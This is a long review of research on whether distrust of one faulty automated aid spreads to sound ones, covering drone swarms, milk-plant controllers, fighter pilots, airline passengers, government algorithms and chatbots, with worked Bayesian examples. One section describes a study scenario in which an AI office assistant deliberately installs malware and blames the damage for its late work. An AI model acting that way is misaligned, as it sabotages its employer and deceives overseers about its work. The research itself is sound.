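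The lower ratings for finding targets would be harder to defend if the damaged swarm had found as many targets as the intact one, because people would then have misjudged something that had already happened. If the damaged swarm had found fewer, they would have been right to think so.

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels of Autonomy*, found that people tend to base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because they cannot clearly see how well it is doing its task. A swarm with many disabled robots may look ragged, and people may trust it less because of that overall appearance, without their distrust spreading from the broken robots to the working ones.

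The swarm experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities because participants rated their trust in the swarm as a whole. A person who completely trusted every working robot and did not trust any broken one would still give the damaged swarm a lower score. The equivalent for Shaw's drones would be to ask students how much they trusted the fleet without asking about drones two to four.

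Lower trust in a less reliable swarm can also help the operator. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020) reports that people working with a highly reliable swarm made more correct acceptances but fewer correct rejections, meaning they were better at going along with the swarm when it was right but worse at stopping it when it was wrong. An operator whose trust stayed high as a swarm began to fail would catch fewer of its mistakes while it was making more of them.

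### When one slow robot misleads the others

So far the working robots in a damaged swarm have counted as sound. In many swarms they are not, because a faulty robot changes how its neighbours move. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, simulated six drones flying at 5 metres per second, one or two of which had a motor fault that cut their top speed to 40% or 70% of normal and pushed them off course. Leaving aside the rules for avoiding collisions and steering towards the target, each drone repeatedly set its velocity to the average of its own and its neighbours':

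new velocity = (own velocity + sum of neighbours' velocities) ÷ (number of neighbours + 1)

A healthy drone flying at 5 metres per second might have one healthy neighbour flying at the same speed and one that can manage only 2 metres per second. If all three are heading the same way, the drone's new speed is the average, (5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 3, or 4 metres per second. It is now flying too slowly, although its motor works properly. At the next update it passes this lower speed on to its own neighbours, and errors in direction spread in the same way.

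This differs from the gauges and from Shaw's drones, where an error in one aid had no effect on the others. An operator who loses trust in the healthy members of such a swarm may be judging their behaviour correctly.

Viewers in a study by Pang and Liu seem to have lost little trust in a swarm with a faulty drone until the fault visibly affected the swarm's path. Pang and Liu recruited the viewers online and showed them videos of three missions in sequence. With a faulty drone in the swarm, mean trust was 3.3 out of 5 in the first mission, 1.8 in the second and 2.1 in the third. In the first mission, the errors had not yet built up enough to bend the swarm's path, and viewers were right about whether something was wrong only 55% of the time, compared with 96% and 89% in the later missions.

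In a companion experiment, the same researchers had 50 online volunteers watch six simulated drones, one with a failing motor, switch from one task to another (Pang and Liu, 2020, *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*). In a simulated area 50 metres across, the swarm ended up 20.6 metres from its target in one scenario and 9.8 metres in the other, and mean trust in the swarm was 1.94 and 2.18 out of 5, respectively. When the researchers used a control method that limited the faulty drone's influence, the swarm came within about 3 metres of its target and mean trust rose to 3.83 and 4.08. The faulty drone had lowered trust in the whole swarm, but it had also taken the whole swarm off course.

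The volunteers were much worse at finding the failed drone. In the two scenarios, 51% and 41% of them located the fault from the abnormal behaviour of a local group of drones, while only 11% and 17% picked out the failed drone directly. They still described the task as close to "easy". Pang and Liu also asked for trust ratings of individual drones, which could have shown whether people distrusted the healthy ones more than their flying deserved, but they report results only for the swarm.

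This failure to identify the faulty drone matters because, in the papers' control method, each drone still averages its neighbours' velocities but gives more weight to drones that people trust and less to those they distrust. With the first paper's settings, marking the slow drone as failed cuts its weight to a fifth of a healthy neighbour's, as long as the drones fly close together. The healthy drone in the example above would then slow only to (5 + 5 + 0.2 × 2) ÷ 2.2, or about 4.7 metres per second.

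This requires a separate, accurate trust score for each drone. In these experiments, the scores came from earlier studies of human trust. A live operator who could see only that some part of the swarm was misbehaving might also lower the scores of healthy drones nearby. The other drones would then give less weight to velocities that could have helped correct their course.

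## The case for component-specific trust

Most of Pang and Liu's volunteers could not tell which drone had failed, so they could hardly have confined their distrust to it. The case for component-specific trust is that people do confine their distrust when they know which aid failed. In its strongest form, the position is that operators judge each aid separately if they have had time to learn what each one does and can see which one erred. On this view, the pull-down in the gauge experiments occurred because students spent a short session with several very similar aids.

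The claim applies only to practised operators, so results from novices cannot refute it. Support for it would have to come from cases in which practised operators saw one aid fail and still trusted the others as much as if it had not failed.

According to Lee and See's review, people base trust on what an aid has done, how it works and what its designers built it for. To trust one function differently from another, they may need this information about each function. This suggests that knowing which component failed should matter, because someone who knows only that "the system" made a mistake can judge each component only by the record of the whole system.

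### Three controllers in a milk plant

The oldest evidence comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt one version of it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump moves raw milk from a main vat to a heater. A three-way valve then sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, returns cooler milk to the main vat, and sends hotter milk, which has burned, to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

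Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) used a plant with three subsystems, each of which could run manually or automatically. According to Lopez and colleagues, one subsystem occasionally failed to perform an action, but this did not affect trust in the other two, which worked perfectly. Lopez and colleagues count this as component-specific trust, even by their strict definition.

The plant's subsystems are easier to tell apart than eight gauges with eight similar aids, because a pump and a heater do different jobs and show different readings. But a fault in one subsystem can look like a fault in another. Milk that moves too slowly through the heater gets too hot, so a pump fault can burn the milk and look like a heater fault. Operators who blamed the right subsystem must have understood something about how the plant worked, and the gauge tasks gave students little chance to build that kind of understanding.

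John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. In Lee and See's terms, an operator's trust can therefore have high functional specificity, meaning that it is specific to one component, but low temporal specificity, meaning that it lags behind that component's current performance.

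In the second experiment, John Lee modelled how operators divided the work between themselves and the three automatic controllers. Trust, confidence in their own manual control and each person's standing bias together accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in their use of the controllers. The same model worked under different fault conditions in the third experiment. Self-confidence can hide a change in trust, because an operator who has begun to doubt a good controller may keep using it for fear of doing worse by hand. Steady use of the sound subsystems would therefore be weak evidence that distrust had not spread, and the ratings of trust in each subsystem are better evidence.

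In the fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. A supervisor of Shaw's drones should do the same, giving extra checks to the drone that needs them. An operator who wrongly lost trust in a sound controller would therefore have less attention for the faulty one.

### Where distrust stopped

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) directly studied how far distrust spreads within an automated plant. They found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same plant or in other systems.

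The pump had two functions. Its control function delivered the flow the operator requested, and its display function showed the flow the pump was delivering. Jieun Lee, who repeated the design, made each function accurate, wrong by a constant 10%, or randomly wrong, which gives nine combinations. She reports that Muir and Moray found no significant effect for the three-way valve, which was the independent component.

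The spread of distrust within the pump is hard to classify as a failure to discriminate. Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres per second and the display reads 20.5. Either the pump is delivering too much or the display is wrong, and the operator can't tell which from the reading alone, so doubting both is reasonable. Operators could check the valve separately, because they could see the milk's temperature and where the valve sent it. Distrust spread between the two pump functions whose errors operators could easily confuse but did not reach the valve, as the component-specific position predicts.

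Jieun Lee's replications give mixed support even for the spread of distrust within the pump. In one, which analysed ten engineering students, average trust in the pump's control was 80.8 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 69.0 when it was randomly wrong. The evidence that control errors reduced trust in the display was poor. Trust in the display was lower with constant control errors (64.5 against 71.1) but not with random ones, and a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect. An earlier replication with nine students found no significant effect on either rating. It collected trust ratings only for the pump because Muir and Moray had found no effect for the valve, so it did not retest whether distrust spreads to the valve.

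Muir and Moray's original result for the valve comes from only six operators, all male engineering students. By a rough calculation, an experiment that compares six people's ratings under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if that difference is about 1.4 times its standard deviation across people. That is a very large effect, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest loss of trust in the valve.

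Still, the same six people did notice the pump's faults. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, including one that had no effect on the plant's output. If distrust in the pump had spread to the valve at close to full strength, their trust ratings for the valve should have fallen too. Distrust may still have spread partially, as it seems to have done in the drone and gauge experiments.

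Muir and Moray's operators also knew the plant well. They completed seven training sessions and had to reach 80% performance before the main experiment. They then used the automatic pump only about 12% of the time, compared with 64% and 27% in Jieun Lee's two replications. Someone who mostly runs the pump by hand has a good chance of learning what a pump fault looks like. Supervisors of drones and swarms rarely get this practice, since the vehicles fly themselves.

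None of this shows that time or training produced the separation. Muir and Moray found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions, and all their operators had been through the training. To test the "given time" part of the position, a study would need to collect trust ratings for the sound components early and late in training, or compare trained and untrained operators on the same plant.

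### Thirteen fighter pilots

*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (Lyons, Mator et al., 2024) is the most direct challenge to system-wide trust. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment and includes an interview with Lyons, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Lyons ran the experiment because earlier work had taken place only in laboratories, so nobody knew whether the effect would appear among real operators doing a more realistic task.

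The participants were 13 experienced fighter pilots, some active and some retired, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and the F-35. They sat in an immersive cockpit simulator and supervised four uncrewed combat aircraft through six scenarios. In each scenario, a pilot had to watch the four aircraft for errors, report any unusual behaviour, and choose one to strike a ground target. One aircraft made errors in four of the scenarios, and all four aircraft worked perfectly in the other two. Each pilot therefore made 24 observations of an aircraft, and the aircraft was faulty in four of them.

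The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The pilots distinguished it from the rest, and it significantly increased their workload, so the result is not explained by pilots failing to notice the fault or not caring about it. The two perfect scenarios provide the baseline for testing whether distrust spreads.

The pilots had more distrust to spread across their fleet than participants in most earlier experiments did. If each observation counts as right or wrong, their fleet was right 83% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Shaw's fleet with one faulty drone. Under the averaging formula with *w* = 0.5, an aircraft that never erred would lose about 8 points of trust in the pilots' fleet and 3.75 in Shaw's. Other things being equal, a habit of averaging should have been easier to see in the pilots.

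The two studies also differed in size, with 161 participants in Shaw and 13 in Lyons and colleagues. By a rough calculation, a paired comparison with 13 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop in trust of about 0.85 standard deviations. The chance is under 40% for a moderate drop of 0.5 and about 17% for a small drop of 0.3. The calculation assumes that each pilot contributes one difference score. Averaging over several scenarios makes each pilot's score less noisy, which helps, but the sample is still 13 pilots.

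By the same arithmetic, even if the pilots' average trust in the sound aircraft had been exactly the same whether or not another aircraft was faulty, the 95% confidence interval would still run from a drop of 0.6 standard deviations to a rise of 0.6. Ross found that students' trust in the better of two unlike robots fell by 0.53 standard deviations. The two figures use different standard deviations, so the comparison is loose, but fighter pilots could have a drop of roughly that size without this experiment detecting it. The experiment does make a collapse of trust in the whole fleet unlikely.

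The procedure also helped the pilots distinguish between the aircraft. Those who overlooked an error were told about it, so every pilot knew which aircraft was at fault. This makes the experiment a fair test of the claim that people confine their distrust to the faulty aid when they know which one it is. It is a poorer guide to missions in which a wrong label or a drifting course goes unannounced. Knowing which aid is faulty may also not be enough alone. Shaw's informed students knew this too, but Walliser and colleagues reported that the students still rated the sound drones as less trustworthy.

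As a behavioural measure, the choice of aircraft for the strike can show only which one a pilot trusted most. A pilot who had lost some trust in all four would still choose one of the three good ones, as would a pilot who judged each aircraft entirely separately. A study that aimed to detect a pull-down through behaviour would have to give pilots a way to refuse all four, such as making the strike themselves.

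Lyons and colleagues also tried to make the aircraft easier to tell apart. They varied the naming schemes and suggested that the aircraft had different capabilities, but neither step had a detectable effect on the pilots' trust. This surprised Lyons, who thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to use the differences. A simpler possibility is that the pilots already kept the aircraft separate, so better labels had nothing to improve. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from labels, just as it was too small to rule out a moderate pull-down.

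Pilots who trusted the aircraft more reported lower workload. Dolan presents this as a hint that trust might make supervising unreliable machines less demanding. But pilots who were coping well could equally have come to trust the aircraft more, and a correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The pilots' experience may well explain the result, but no group of students flew the same scenarios, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of the simulator, the errors or the announcements. "This was just one study, with a pretty small sample size", Lyons told Dolan, and he asked for replications with other groups and in other fields. He recommended more firmly that researchers test such theories in realistic settings, and with people other than students wherever possible.

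### Human and machine advisers

Ross's 2008 dissertation, which had far more participants than the pilot study, shows that people's trust in each partner is partly separate. She concluded that people adjusted their trust and reliance to each partner's actual reliability, but that the other partner still biased that trust and reliance.

Her ratings allow a rough estimate of how separately people judged the two aids in a pair. Among pairs with equal reliability, people rated the 95% aids 1.48 points higher than the 75% aids on the nine-point scale. When one of each worked side by side, the gap was 0.81 points, a little over half as large. In the averaging formula, this corresponds to a *w* of about 0.45, almost midway between the two strategies. The estimate is crude because it pools the robots with the supposed people, and because the fall in trust in the better aid could be due to chance.

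People's behaviour stayed closer to component-specific trust. Their agreement with either aid barely depended on the other one. Agreement is a coarse measure, but these results show no sign that people abandoned a good aid because of a bad one.

People's beliefs about their advisers seem to have mattered, though in an unexpected way. The next table adds up the changes Ross found in mixed pairs to show how much closer together the two ratings moved.

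| What participants believed the aids were | Narrowing of the gap in trust (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Two robots of different types | 0.76 |
| Two robots of the same type | 0.36 |
| Two people | 0.24 |

The first figure is twice the second, but it should be smaller if describing robots as different types helped people judge each one separately. With about 33 people in each group, the difference could easily be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that a label is enough. The pilots' indifference to the aircraft's names and capabilities also suggests that a label may not be enough.

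Participants distinguished most between the two advisers presented as human, the only pair that showed a hint of a contrast effect. After an obvious error, they were also less likely to agree with the next recommendation from a "human" adviser than with one from a robot that had made the same error. This stronger reaction is compatible with judging each adviser separately, and it may reflect an expectation that a person, unlike a machine, should have known better.

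Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found a related difference in the pasteurisation plant. As Lee and See describe the experiment, operators could hand over control of the pump to a partner, which some believed was an automatic controller and others believed was another operator. The partner was always the same automatic controller. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when operators thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, they also delegated more if they believed that they themselves appeared less trustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but share the responsibility when they work with a person.

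Researchers sometimes cite this experiment alongside Lee and Moray's, but it does not test whether distrust spreads between aids, since only one pump was available for delegation. It does show that people responded differently to identical behaviour from the same controller depending on whom they thought they were dealing with. The number of separate trust judgments a person makes may therefore depend partly on how many separate partners they believe they have. That would fit the smart-home study by Lopez and colleagues, where trust fell only for the faulty room when each room had its own voice.

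The students in that smart home were also more selective in their behavior than in their ratings. Whether they heard one voice or four, they reduced their use of only the faulty room's automation. They saw each room's result after every trial, and the tasks were easy enough to do by hand, so avoiding the faulty component took little effort.

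## The case that spreading distrust can be a sound inference

An operator who sees one aid fail can reasonably doubt others that may share its fault. If four drones run the same software and one of them mislabels a truck, the software may be at fault, in which case the other three have the same fault and haven't shown it yet. Researchers on both sides of the dispute usually treat separate trust as the correct response and any spread of distrust as a mistake. That is fair for the gauge experiments, where the experimenters had made the neighbouring aids perfect, but outside the laboratory nobody guarantees that the other aids are sound.

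This third position is about what people ought to conclude, so an experiment cannot refute it just by showing that distrust spread or didn't. Experiments can still test whether people's distrust fits the evidence, spreading when aids probably share a fault and fading when the other aids turn out to work.

### Which aids share the fault

Lee and See note that people use what an aid does to draw conclusions about how it works, so one aid's error can affect trust in another. An operator who sees one drone give a wrong label may infer that its software confuses trucks with tanks. The operator may then distrust any other drone that works the same way, although it has made no errors. The same reasoning can also create trust. Lee and See cite the example of people who trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

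Lee and See favour high functional specificity because it makes trust more likely to match what a particular component can do. Specificity is a means to that match, not the goal itself. If four drones have the same weakness, an operator's trust may match each drone's reliability better if the operator judges them as one system than if the operator waits for each to fail separately.

Shaw suggested something similar when he discussed future research at the end of the four-drone experiment. He wrote that a fleet of different vehicles might encourage operators to trust each one separately, but that this may be the more accurate strategy only if the systems' functions differ. "Differ" needs a narrower meaning here, because to predict errors, an operator needs to know whether the cause of the first aid's error is also present in the second. A cracked lens may affect only one of two drones of the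 same model, while drones that look different and do different jobs can carry the same faulty navigation chip.

| Cause of the first drone's error | Other drones to doubt |
| --- | --- |
| A cracked lens | None |
| A bad batch of cameras | Those with cameras from that batch |
| An error in the recognition software | All those running the same version |
| Jamming of the position signal | All those in the area, whatever their make |

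An operator rarely knows what caused an aid's error when it happens. The sensible response is to distrust the other aids in proportion to how likely they are to share the cause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four drones run the same recognition software, and the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw. Each drone's labels are right 70% of the time if the software has the flaw and 98% of the time if it does not. Before the mission, the expected accuracy of each drone is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 98%, or 92.4%.

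Then the first drone gets a label wrong. Flawed software does this 30% of the time and sound software only 2% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance of a flaw:

(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.06 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 79%

The expected accuracy of the other three drones falls to about 75.9%, although none of them has made a mistake.

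Suppose instead that each drone has its own separate 20% chance of a flaw, such as a damaged camera. The same error still raises the chance of a flaw in the first drone to 79%, but the expected accuracy of the others stays at 92.4%. An operator who is unsure which case applies should expect an accuracy in between. If shared and separate flaws are equally likely, the other drones' expected accuracy falls to about 84%. If there is only a 10% chance that flaws are shared, it falls to about 91%. The correct value of the weight *w* in the averaging formula therefore depends on how likely the aids are to fail together.

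Whether spreading distrust is sound also depends on how much the operator has seen of the other aids. In the shared-flaw case, each correct label makes a flaw less likely, because sound software produces correct labels more often than flawed software does. The next table follows the second drone after the first drone's error.

| Correct labels in a row from the second drone | Chance of a shared flaw | Expected accuracy of every drone |
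| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 97.9% |

Justified distrust should therefore fade as the other drones build a record. It takes about eight correct labels to cancel one error, because flawed software is 15 times as likely as sound software to make an error but not much less likely to get a label right. A perfectly rational operator would lose trust quickly and regain it more slowly. An experimenter who asked this operator for trust ratings just after the first error would find a large pull-down.

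The order of events does not affect the result. If the second drone gives its 20 correct labels before the first drone makes its error, the chance of a shared flaw is still 0.4%. One mistake should therefore barely change what someone with long experience of a fleet thinks of it, though a newcomer who sees the same mistake has good reason to change their mind.

Because any flaw would be shared, the second drone's good record also suggests that the first drone is sound and that its error was one of the rare mistakes sound software makes. That conclusion would be wrong if only the first drone kept failing. Suppose each of the four drones labels ten targets, and the first gets three wrong while the others get none wrong. Under the example's assumptions, those records are about 42 times as likely if the drones have separate flaws as if any flaw is shared. Either way, the expected accuracy of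 the other three drones is close to 98%.

The argument therefore justifies an early loss of trust in sound aids but not a lasting one. According to Walliser and colleagues, the informed students in Shaw's experiment still trusted the sound drones too little. The argument hardly justifies their distrust, because if they believed the accuracy figures they received, they did not need to infer how accurate the drones were.

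The uninformed students' behavior is easier to justify, because a record helps only if the operator can tell that the labels were right. A label that a student accepts without opening the photograph adds nothing to the record. Errors are also less informative when the checks are unreliable. If the operator in the example misjudges one photograph in ten, a single disagreement with the first drone raises the chance of a shared flaw to 42%, not 79%.

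The example also relies on errors being random, but real faults often aren't. If the software fails only at dusk, 20 correct labels at noon do not rule out the fault. Drones that depend on the same position signal may all work until they enter a jammed area and then fail together. In such cases, an operator would be right to keep doubting the other drones despite their good records, at least under the conditions in which the first one failed.

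### Oxygen masks and landing gear

People who reason about common causes should spread more distrust between aids that seem likely to share a fault. In Ross's study, the closest test of this among the experiments described so far, trust in a pair of robots instead converged more when participants believed the robots were of different types. However, the groups were small, and participants could also use a record of each robot to judge it.

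Airline passengers usually have no such record, so a visible failure somewhere on the aircraft may be the only evidence they have. Winter and colleagues recruited 98 people from European countries online for an oxygen-mask survey like the American one described earlier. Participants rated the same five devices. In the failure group's version, the pilot announced that the automation controlling the masks had failed and that there was no emergency.

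Trust was lower in the failure group (*F*(1, 96) = 9.21, *p* = 0.003), and the failure accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's average ratings. Those averages include ratings of the masks, but Winter and colleagues reported that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. The losses may not have been equal across devices, since the test for a difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.066).

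Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" to presume that the failed component is related to the others, which seems too harsh. The same airline maintains all five devices, so a passenger who sees one fail might reasonably wonder whether the rest are well maintained. Even so, the masks should lose more trust than the landing gear because they definitely failed. Nearly equal losses would make sense only if passengers were almost sure of a cause that affected every device alike, as the software flaw does in the drone example. A fault in the aircraft's whole electrical system might be such a cause, but the pilot's announcement mentioned only the automation for the masks.

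Later surveys found the same spread in other settings. In 2016, Rice and colleagues found in two experiments, the American survey of 94 people and one with 120 people online, that a faulty fuel light lowered trust in a car's brakes. The only predictor they found of how much trust a person lost was how negatively that person felt when automation failed. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues surveyed 782 people in the United States and India about aircraft and rental cars and again found that distrust spread. A common cause is fairly plausible in a rental car, since a company that ignores a broken fuel light may also neglect the brakes.

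Two other studies asked about trust in people as well as machines. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave 392 Americans and Indians the oxygen-mask scenario in 2016. Trust fell in the other devices, the crew, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The effect was still large when the masks were left out of the analysis (*F*(1, 388) = 84.3, *p* < 0.001). Mehta and Rice describe this as contagion, but distrust of the maintenance manager and the chief executive is easy to defend, because they are responsible for the condition of the aircraft. It is harder to see why a false mask release should reduce trust in the co-pilot.

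Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, reversed the scenario. Their 400 participants, again from the two countries, imagined a flight that began to descend unexpectedly, after which the pilot admitted making an error. Trust in the other people and in the automated devices fell about as much as in the mask study (*F*(1, 396) = 92.9, *p* < 0.001, excluding the pilot).

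A pilot's mistake has few plausible causes in common with a fault in the landing gear or a seat video screen. Someone might suspect that an airline that trains its pilots badly also maintains its aircraft badly, but that connection is weak and should reduce trust less than a failed device does. The two losses of trust were similar in size, which suggests that many people were not reasoning about causes. The comparison is imperfect, because an unexpected descent is more frightening than a false alarm with the masks.

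### Feelings or reasons

Both Mehta papers conclude that emotion drives the loss of trust. Participants rated how they felt about the scenario, and the researchers tested how much of the link between the failure and trust in the devices remained after controlling for those feelings. In the next table, zero means no link and −1 means a perfect one.

| Participants | What failed | Link with trust in the devices | Link after allowing for feelings |
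| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indians, Mehta and Rice | Oxygen masks | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Americans, Mehta and colleagues | Pilot | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| Indians, Mehta and colleagues | Pilot | −0.26 | −0.06 |

In the pilot study, feelings accounted for nearly all of the link, which Mehta and colleagues take as a sign that emotion, not logic, influenced the responses. In the mask study, feelings accounted for about half of the link among Indian participants. This is roughly what we would expect if people reason a little more when a machine has failed and the question is about other machines. However, the two studies used different people, and the difference could have other causes.

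The analysis cannot really separate emotion from reasoning. A passenger who concludes that the airline neglects its aircraft will feel worse about the flight as a result. The feeling would then statistically explain the loss of trust, even though an inference produced both. The researchers also measured feelings and trust in the same short questionnaire, so a participant's general impression of the flight could have shaped both sets of answers.

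A better test would change passengers' mood without changing their evidence, or the reverse. A rude neighbour should spoil a passenger's mood but is not evidence about the landing gear. If trust in the landing gear fell anyway, the cause would be emotional. Alternatively, the pilot could explain that the masks had a defective part that no other device on board contained. Passengers who reason about causes should then regain most of their trust in the autopilot, even if they still feel shaken.

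Differences between people are also hard to interpret. Americans reacted more strongly than Indians in both studies. In the mask study, the failure lowered Americans' average feelings from 1.16 to −1.30 and Indians' from 1.03 to −0.51. All of them had read about the same failure, but people with different beliefs about how often airlines neglect their aircraft can rationally draw different conclusions from it, just as two operators would if they started with different estimates of how likely a software flaw was.

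### From one government algorithm to another

Mehta and colleagues did not ask participants how similar or related they thought the parts of the aircraft were. That question is central to *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 preregistered experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, on how people generalise from failures in public services. In a typical experiment, participants read a news article about a mistake in calculating disability benefits in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong.

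People expected more failure from the second algorithm than from the second person (5.32 against 4.84). The gap was similar in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in computing. In another experiment, scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about algorithms did not predict who generalised more. So the effect does not seem to come simply from ignorance of the technology.

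Longoni and colleagues attribute the extra generalisation to how alike algorithms seem. Participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this difference statistically accounted for the effect. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity, is to see more variety in one's own groups than in others.

This fits reasoning about common causes quite well, since an aid's failure should count for more against aids that resemble it. One experiment tested the idea directly by varying what 403 participants knew about the systems. Some read that different states use different contractors, and that the resulting algorithms therefore have very little in common. Some of those who had read about a human failure read a matching note about people.

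| Who failed | No information about similarity | Members of the group described as very different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 5.28 | 4.64 |
| Person | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The note lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm by 0.64 points, and the remaining gap between algorithms and people was no longer statistically significant. The note did not change expectations about people, whom participants seem to have already seen as varied. This is the best evidence here that people spread distrust less when they learn that two systems are unlikely to share a fault. However, the note stated outright that the algorithms were hard to group together, so attentive participants could easily guess what the researchers expected.

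The result also does not show that distrust stopped spreading. Every participant read about a failure, so the experiments measured only how much more participants generalised from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. A group that had not read about a failure might also have rated the second algorithm at 4.64, or well below that. This is like having no measurement from before the first error in the drone example.

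The paper's full title refers to people who "overgeneralize", but the experiments have no correct answer against which to judge the ratings. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies build their own or hire various contractors. That is plausible, but two contractors may use similar methods or make the same mistake about a complicated rule. To show that people generalise too much, someone would need to measure how often a failure in one state predicts a failure in another.

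In a further experiment with 304 people, the second algorithm only assisted a person, who made the final decision. Expected failure then fell from 5.39 to 4.30, about the same as for a person working alone (4.60). Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates the extra generalisation. A simpler reading is that participants expected the person to catch some of the algorithm's errors. They could have distrusted the algorithm as much as before while trusting the combined process more.

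A family that doesn't apply for benefits because an unrelated system failed loses money it is entitled to. Among 201 people who were pregnant or had a child under 18, those who read about a failed algorithm in another state were less inclined to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm than those who read about a human failure. The averages were 3.97 and 2.93, on a scale where 7 meant they were unlikely to apply. If the two systems do share a fault, the family's caution is more understandable, though it would probably still do better to apply and check the calculation.

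### From one chatbot to all AIs

Kentucky's algorithm at least does the same job as the one in Arkansas. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether bad behaviour by one AI also affects opinions of much broader groups. Their participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the comparison version, the assistant followed the normal procedure for installing software, which gave the study a neutral baseline that the government experiments lacked.

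The first experiment had 720 participants and asked about narrow groups. Those who read about a chatbot rated chatbot assistants in general, and those who read about a person rated human personal assistants in general. In both cases, the bad behaviour made participants think the whole group was more likely to act immorally, less likely to act morally and less deserving of moral concern. Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the effect spread among chatbots and among people. People therefore do not always generalise more from machines than from humans, as they did in the study by Longoni and colleagues.

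The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and widened the groups to all AIs and all humans. The AI's behaviour still affected opinions of AIs in general, but the human's behaviour no longer affected opinions of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are.

Part of the difference may be reasonable. Most people have met thousands of others, so one story about a dishonest human assistant should hardly change their opinion of people in general, just as one error after a long run of correct labels hardly changes the chance of a software flaw. The participants in the first experiment had much less experience of AI, and only about 27% said they used AI or robotic devices at work. A single case should therefore change their opinion of AI more.

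How much one system's misconduct should count against another depends on what the two share. If two chatbots run on the same model, the misconduct of one is good evidence about the other. It is much weaker evidence about a system built by another company with different training methods, and weaker still about the recognition software in a drone, which has little in common with a chatbot beyond the label "AI". A judgment about all AIs ignores these differences. The experiments measured moral judgments about an invented character, so they show how readily opinions spread, but not whether people would stop relying on a system that had worked well for them.

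People can also misjudge how much an error reveals about the system that made it. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study that found people assume tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They then infer too much from an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, although such a failure need not mean poor performance overall. In the drone example, the chance of a flaw jumped to 79% because sound software almost never made that kind of error. If sound and flawed software misread an obvious truck equally often, for instance because of glare, the error would be no evidence of a flaw in any of the drones. An operator who thinks "no competent system could get that wrong" might distrust the whole fleet anyway.

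Ratings alone rarely show which of these lines of thought a person followed. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI. Interviews can show whether someone doubted a second teammate because they suspected the same fault or because the first failure had simply made them uneasy. But people are not always right about their own reasons, so the interviews would need to accompany experiments that vary whether the teammates actually share a fault.

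## Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in almost everything that could matter, including who took part, how long they used the aids, how busy they were and what the researchers measured. The table compares the main experiments. It omits those on swarms because their participants rated the swarm as a whole. A dash marks a detail missing from published summaries.

| Study | Operators | Time with the system | Aids | Reliability gap | Workload | Culprit named? | Measure | Effect on sound aids |
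| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Moray, 1992 and 1994 | 18 people in 1992 | Several sessions | 3 controllers, 1 faulty | Occasional failures against none | One process, manual control allowed | – | Ratings | No loss |
| Muir and Moray, 1996 | 6 students | Seven training sessions, then the experiment | Pump and valve, pump faulty | Constant or random pump errors against none | One process, manual control allowed | – | Ratings | No significant loss |
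| Ross, 2008 | Students | One session | 2 robots, 1 poorer | 20 points | Judging video clips | – | Ratings, agreement | Small loss, partly within chance |
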